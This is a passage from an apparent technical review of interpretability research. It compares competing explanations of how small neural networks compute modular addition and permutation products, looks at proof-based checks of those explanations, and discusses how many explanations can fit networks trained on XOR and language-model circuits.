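The claim of a shared algorithm is much weaker evidence about mechanism. A single wave is positive on one continuous arc of its circle, and any such arc is an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons activate on approximate cosets, but the proof assumes that each neuron has a single frequency. Any network of such neurons with suitable phases therefore fits the description, including Gromov's hand-written one, which uses neither attention nor an absolute value to multiply. The shared algorithm rules out some explanations of a trained network, such as a stored table, but can't help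 us choose between Clock and Pizza.

### Whether Clock occurs in practice

Some of the same researchers later made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention use the same algorithm, and that the Clock circuit described by Zhong and colleagues is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

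They group the neurons by frequency and look at each group's pre-ReLU inputs together. Each pair (a, b) then becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If attention had already computed the angle of the sum, as in Clock, the points would lie on a circle. If it had only added the embeddings, they would fill a disc, because the midpoint of two points on a circle can lie anywhere inside it.

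The Pizza and Clock networks released by Zhong and colleagues both gave a disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. So did a network without attention that adds the embeddings. The points of a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which needed four dimensions.

A theorem explains these shapes. Suppose every neuron in a group has the input cos(wa + φ1) + cos(wb + φ2). If φ1 = φ2 in each neuron, every input is a combination of two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are the coordinates of a disc. If the phases vary independently, the inputs are combinations of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which describe a torus. The disc is a projection of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard both as versions of one structure.

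The theorem assumes inputs without products, so it can't show that attention does not multiply. The evidence has to come from trained networks, in this case 703 of each of four types. If φ1 = φ2, the pair (a, b) that activates a neuron most should have a = b. This held for nearly all neurons in networks that add the embeddings, and for most neurons in networks with either kind of attention. The maximum mean discrepancy between types, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.03 between ordinary and constant attention, but 0.17 to 0.20 between either of these and the networks with side-by-side embeddings.

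This is good evidence that neurons in the two kinds of transformer usually receive similar inputs. But a small deviation from the disc can have a large effect on the logits. Suppose a wave in a+b makes up 1% of the variance in the inputs of a Pizza network's neurons, with phases that match their output weights. A new calculation shows that this wave would change the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| to about |cos(w(a−b)/2)| + 0.17, which would raise the signal for the weakest pairs from almost zero to about 0.17. A wave of this size would fit within the less than 1% of variance that the two dimensions leave unexplained.

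They also found that activity summed over a group of neurons was highest near a = b in the released Clock network, and concluded that the network's logits must depend on a−b. This does not follow, because the second wave in the networks of Yip and colleagues removes most of the dependence on a−b from the logits but barely changes the summed activity. Zhong and colleagues measured the correct logits of their Clock network directly and saw no clear dependence on a−b.

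When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong's two metrics using every triple (a, b, c), the scores of the two kinds of transformer overlapped on both metrics, so Zhong's classification is less clean than his two example networks suggest. The scores still differed considerably on average, with a discrepancy between the two kinds of 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.77 for gradient symmetricity. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues even interpret the transformers' large distances from the networks that add embeddings as meaning that the transformers do not perform vector addition, but this is hard to reconcile with the disc.

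The same appendices describe a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention whose inputs already contain a second-order wave in a+b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinear layer. This is more cautious than their claim that the two architectures use the same algorithm, and it fits the mixed mechanism suggested for the original transformer.

### When two mechanisms count as different

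Much of the disagreement is about how detailed a description of a mechanism should be. Zhong and colleagues count two mechanisms as different if their logits depend on a−b in different ways. McCracken and colleagues count them as the same if their neurons pick out approximate cosets. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the shapes formed by the neurons' inputs and by the logits.

The last comparison partly relies on Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities of a shape. They can distinguish a disc from a torus, but not a circle from a ring-shaped band. If a network's logits form a circle, the signal is equally strong for every pair with a given answer, whereas in a band it can be much stronger for some pairs than for others. Betti numbers therefore can't detect this difference in signal strength, which Zhong and colleagues use to distinguish Clock from Pizza.

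Clock and Pizza differ in a practical sense if intervening in the network affects them differently. If we keep only one circle of the embedding, a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should make errors at particular differences between a and b. If we hold attention constant, a network that multiplies there should fail unless its neurons can do the multiplication instead, while Model A would be unaffected. A description in terms of approximate cosets predicts neither result, so for predicting the effects of interventions, Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms, even if many trained networks use some of each.

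The coarser description is enough for other questions. For instance, the argument that a network needs only about ln p frequencies for a good margin depends on the sum of cosines, not on how the network multiplies. But someone who writes the weights by hand has to specify how it multiplies, because the attention scores and the neurons' phases must produce the wave in a+b.

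## Disputed explanations in other tasks, and proof as a stricter test

Researchers have also disagreed about how networks combine permutations, a task closely related to modular addition. Two teams trained the same type of network and reported different mechanisms, each supported by measurements and interventions. A third team then tried to prove from the weights that such networks give correct answers.

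### Permutations and cosets

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of items. For three items, 231 denotes the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Combining two permutations means applying one after the other, and the order matters. Applying 132 first and then 213 gives 231, but the opposite order gives 312. The networks receive two permutations, x and y, and must output xy, the result of applying y first and then x. Five items have 120 permutations, which gives 14,400 input pairs.

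Mathematicians call a set with an operation of this kind a group. The numbers from 0 to p−1 with modular addition are one group, and the permutations of five items, known as S5, are another.

The six permutations of three items can be sorted by where they send 1. The permutations 123 and 132 leave it in place, 213 and 231 send it to 2, and 312 and 321 send it to 3. The first pair is a subgroup, because combining any two of its members gives a member of the pair, and all three pairs are its cosets. Sorting by which item goes to 3 gives cosets of another subgroup.

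Cosets are useful because they let us check simple facts about the product xy. For example, xy sends 1 to 3 exactly when y sends 1 to the item that x sends to 3, so we can check this without knowing what else x and y do. Addition modulo a prime has only trivial subgroups, so only approximate cosets are available.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Fourier algorithm to every finite group. They replace sines and cosines with a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. For modular addition, the matrix of a rotates the plane by the angle w_k a. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

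1. Look up the matrices of the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of the product.
3. Multiply by the inverse matrix of each candidate c and add up the diagonal entries to get the logit of c.

For modular addition, step 3 gives 2 cos(w_k(a+b−c)), the familiar score. For permutations, the standard representation gives one less than the number of items that c and the product send to the same place. A second representation, the sign, depends only on whether a permutation is made up of an even or odd number of swaps.

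Chughtai and colleagues tested this on a network with one layer of 128 ReLU neurons trained on S5. The scores from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only those scores lowered the loss by 70%, and removing them raised it to 7.60, worse than chance. In the neurons tied to the standard representation, the matrix of the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the outputs, but removing that component raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

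They repeated the analysis on seven groups, including addition modulo 113, and concluded that all the networks use this algorithm. However, keeping only the key frequencies did not work equally well in every case. For addition modulo 113, it raised the average loss from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.007 in networks without attention, and from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.02 in transformers. These losses are still far below chance, but Nanda and colleagues had found that the same step lowered the loss.

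In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and 100 on permutations of six items. They noticed that a neuron's input took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

In their account, a neuron might check whether the product sends 1 to 3. It assigns a different number to each item, then takes the number of the item that x sends to 3 and subtracts the number of the item to which y sends 1. The result is zero exactly when the two items are the same, which means the product sends 1 to 3. A positive result raises the logits of permutations that do not send 1 to 3. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so other neurons have to cover those cases. Neurons for the other pairs of items provide the rest of the information about the product.

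### Evidence that fits both accounts

The logits can't settle the dispute. If neurons check every pair of items, a candidate's score depends on how many cosets it shares with the product, which is the number of items that the candidate and the product send to the same place. Stander and colleagues therefore expect the logits to correlate with the scores from representations even if no neuron multiplies matrices.

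The measurements on neurons are also ambiguous. In the network of Chughtai and colleagues, functions of x alone accounted for 39.6% of the neurons' variance, functions of y alone for 37.1%, and the product for 11.3%. A new calculation gives similar shares of 38.8%, 38.8% and 11.8% for a coset neuron for five items with evenly spaced numbers.

Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrix of the product almost exactly from the neurons' outputs. But this would also be possible with a network of coset neurons. Averaged over all input pairs with a given product, the output of the neuron in the example is zero if the product sends 1 to 3 and a fixed positive number otherwise. This average is one entry of the product's permutation matrix, with 0 and 1 swapped and the result rescaled, so the neurons for all pairs of items together give the whole matrix.

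The concentration on cosets distinguishes the accounts. Under the representation account, neurons only have to read from matrices, so their inputs could be any combination of the entries, and most combinations vary within every coset. Stander and colleagues searched all the subgroups for the best match to each neuron. For the vast majority of neurons, less than a millionth of the total variation was within cosets. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, and the representation account does not predict it.

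The coset account is also incomplete. It doesn't explain why each trained neuron uses only one representation, since a neuron's input could mix several and still be constant on cosets.

### Interventions that could not fail

Stander and colleagues also altered the trained networks to test the coset mechanism, and the results matched every prediction. For instance, reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons should do no harm, because a total of zero stays zero, but reversing only one should ruin the answers.

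In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. These networks can't use the coset mechanism because 53 is prime.

| Intervention | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
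| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The figures are mean accuracies, and they move in the same direction in both columns. Taking the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases, although Stander and colleagues had cited this effect as something only their account explains. The interventions would have exposed some wrong explanations, but they could not distinguish a coset network from one that adds with waves. Researchers can discover this limitation only by running the same test on a network where the explanation is known to be false.

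### A description that combines the two

Wu and colleagues found a more complete pattern in the weights. A new example, a hand-built network for three items, can illustrate it. Items 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1. The network has nine ReLU neurons, one for each pair (i, j). Neuron (i, j) takes the value of the item that x sends to i and subtracts the value of the item that y sends j to. Its output weight is −1 for every candidate that sends j to i, and 0 for the others.

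For x = 213 and y = 132, the neurons have these outputs:

| | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| i = 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| i = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The candidate 231 sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, so its logit is minus the sum of neurons (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), which is 0. The other logits are −1 for 132 and 213, and −2 for 123, 312 and 321, so the network correctly outputs 231.

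All 36 input pairs give the same six logits, though their order varies, and the correct answer always has logit 0. This is because the logits depend only on how a candidate differs from the product, just as the logits of the Fourier algorithm depend only on a+b−c. Checking one pair is therefore enough to prove that the network is correct on all 36.

For S5, the corresponding network has 25 such neurons, and a small separate group can handle the sign. In the general description, a representation permutes a finite set of vectors, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, and the network has a neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors. All neurons for one representation use the same values.

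Both earlier accounts were partly right about this network. Its neurons check cosets, as Stander and colleagues claimed, and its output weights are entries of the candidates' matrices. It produces the right scores without first looking up the complete matrices of both inputs.

The new description also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard representation of S5 far more often than another representation that also has four dimensions. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation, which their networks never learned, would need 400 neurons, more than the 128 available.

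Not every network fits this account. If all 25 neurons use the same five values, the standard representation's score explains at most 57% of the variance in their combined logits (a new calculation). In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, it explained 79% of the variance left after accounting for the sign. That network may have used different values in different neurons, which would bring its logits closer to the score.

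### From an explanation to a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their description with a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy. The program receives the trained weights and a label for each neuron that states its place in the proposed mechanism. It then works as follows:

1. Use the labels to build an idealised network that follows the mechanism exactly.
2. Run this network on one input pair to find its margin, which is the same for every pair.
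3. Calculate from the two sets of weights how far the trained network's logits can differ from the idealised ones on each pair.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

The trained network must answer the counted pairs correctly. Wrong labels lower the bound and increase the possible difference between the idealised network and the real weights. They can't produce a false guarantee, because the program always compares the two.

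They applied the program to 100 networks trained on S5 and compared it with running each network on all 14,400 pairs:

| Method | Mean accuracy guaranteed | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from the ρ-set description | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from the coset description | 0% | not given |

The mean was 50.4%, but the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and nothing for about half. Inspection showed that another 45 of the 100 networks departed from the description, either because the values differed between neurons or because neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The mean bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers reported, so checking for those properties alone would not have revealed that nearly half worked somewhat differently.

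The description covered fewer networks for some other groups. Among networks trained on permutations of four items, 48% departed from it, as did 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five items.

The coset description failed for every network, but this doesn't refute it. The description doesn't specify which values a neuron assigns to the cosets or exactly how large the output weights are. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about these, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A result of 0% therefore means that their version of the explanation was too incomplete to guarantee the answers. They built no such program for the representation account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box.

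### What the proof establishes

Checking every pair can prove that the network is 100% accurate without explaining how it works. A shorter proof that relies on the symmetry of the proposed mechanism is evidence for the explanation, because it can succeed only if the trained weights are close enough to the idealised ones for that symmetry to carry over to the real network.

This is a stricter test than most component replacements. If someone replaces a component with a formula and the loss stays low, the unexplained remainder may still matter on some inputs. For every pair, the program has to allow for the largest effect the remainder could have.

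The time saved measures how much the explanation simplifies the network, but it has little practical value here. The 0.75 seconds do not include finding the labels, for which Wu and colleagues ran a fragile clustering step several times per network and kept the result with the best bound. The advantage would grow for larger groups, because the time needed to check every pair is proportional to the cube of the group's size, and the time for the proof to the square.

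A successful proof does not rule out other descriptions. More than one set of idealised weights may be close enough to the trained ones to give a good bound, especially when the margin is large. The same idealised weights can also be described in different ways. For example, cosets and matrices describe the nine neurons above equally well. The proof also covers only accuracy. When Wu and colleagues adapted the method to bound the loss, the results were too loose to be useful.

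### Counting the explanations that pass

For very small networks, researchers can search for every explanation that meets a given standard. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on logic functions. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was trained on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

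In the first of two searches, they listed the parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and for each part, the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 such parts with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

For the second search, they started from two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Neurons qualified only if swapping their values between inputs changed the output exactly as the formula predicted. They found 159 ways to place the formulas in the network, with at least one for each formula.

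As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The true numbers in the first search are higher because Méloux and colleagues left out the larger parts of each network. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

The number of valid explanations fell as a network had to compute more logic functions at once, up to about four functions. XOR has only four possible inputs and one output, so it constrains an explanation very little. A full addition table constrains an explanation much more, so far fewer explanations of the whole network should be valid.

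Much of the multiplicity also comes from location, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this rule, the hand-built network with 45 squaring neurons has at least 31 explanations. Any one of its five frequencies, or any combination of them, is enough to rank the right answer first, which gives 31 parts of the network that add perfectly. All 31 multiply in the same way. Most of them would fail a standard that included the loss.

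The two XOR formulas are a more serious problem because they describe different computations. Modular addition also has rival algorithms, Clock and Pizza, but known measurements can distinguish their pure forms.

### Different circuits in language models

Two studies from 2026 examined whether multiple explanations are also a problem in language models. Researchers often explain a language model's behaviour with a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to produce it. Automatic methods find circuits by removing connections that have little effect.

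In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They always used the task of copying a sequence of words or word fragments, but varied how common these were in the training data. The circuits for common and rare items contained different connections, which would normally suggest different mechanisms.

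However, connections that the search found only with rare items also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between common and rare items did not disturb the computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

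To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Removing components directly had confirmed that the two rules used different parts, and the tests detected this difference in all six models. The result covers only connections between whole components, so the models could still treat common and rare items differently inside a component.

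Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports the opposite for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch off a component and how to score a circuit. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. In about 48% of the circuits the behaviour was mainly in early layers, and in 44% it was mainly in late layers. The circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different descriptions of the same mechanism.

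The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the method, including the definition of success. Circuits selected for different properties may well behave differently. Mahale also studied only one model and one task, so his results can't show how common the problem is.

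Lists of components would also be a poor guide to modular addition, because a circuit that recorded only which components are connected would look the same for Clock and Pizza. Both pass the embeddings through attention to the neurons and then to the logits.

### Proofs for modular addition

The error limits that Yip and colleagues derived from weights come closest to a proof for a trained modular addition network, but they are too loose to guarantee correct answers. The method of Wu and colleagues could in principle go further. For an ideal Clock network with p = 113, one input pair would give the margin for all the others, while an ideal Pizza network would need 113 pairs, one for each value of a−b. In both cases, the program would have to compare actual weights, including those in attention, so it could expose a mistake that restricted loss does not reveal.

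The main obstacle is that trained networks have too few neurons to follow the ρ-set description exactly. For S5, five vectors are enough because the permutations only rearrange them. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations by multiples of 1/113 of a turn, and the smallest set of vectors they rearrange has 113 members. One neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors would take 12,769 neurons per frequency, while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues has 512 in total.

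A trained network has far fewer phases, so its logits are only approximately symmetric. Wu and colleagues suspect that their S5 networks with missing pairs similarly approximate a sum by numerical integration. Their program could not guarantee anything for those networks. A useful proof for modular addition would need a tight bound on the error of that approximation and an account of how attention and ReLU share the multiplication.
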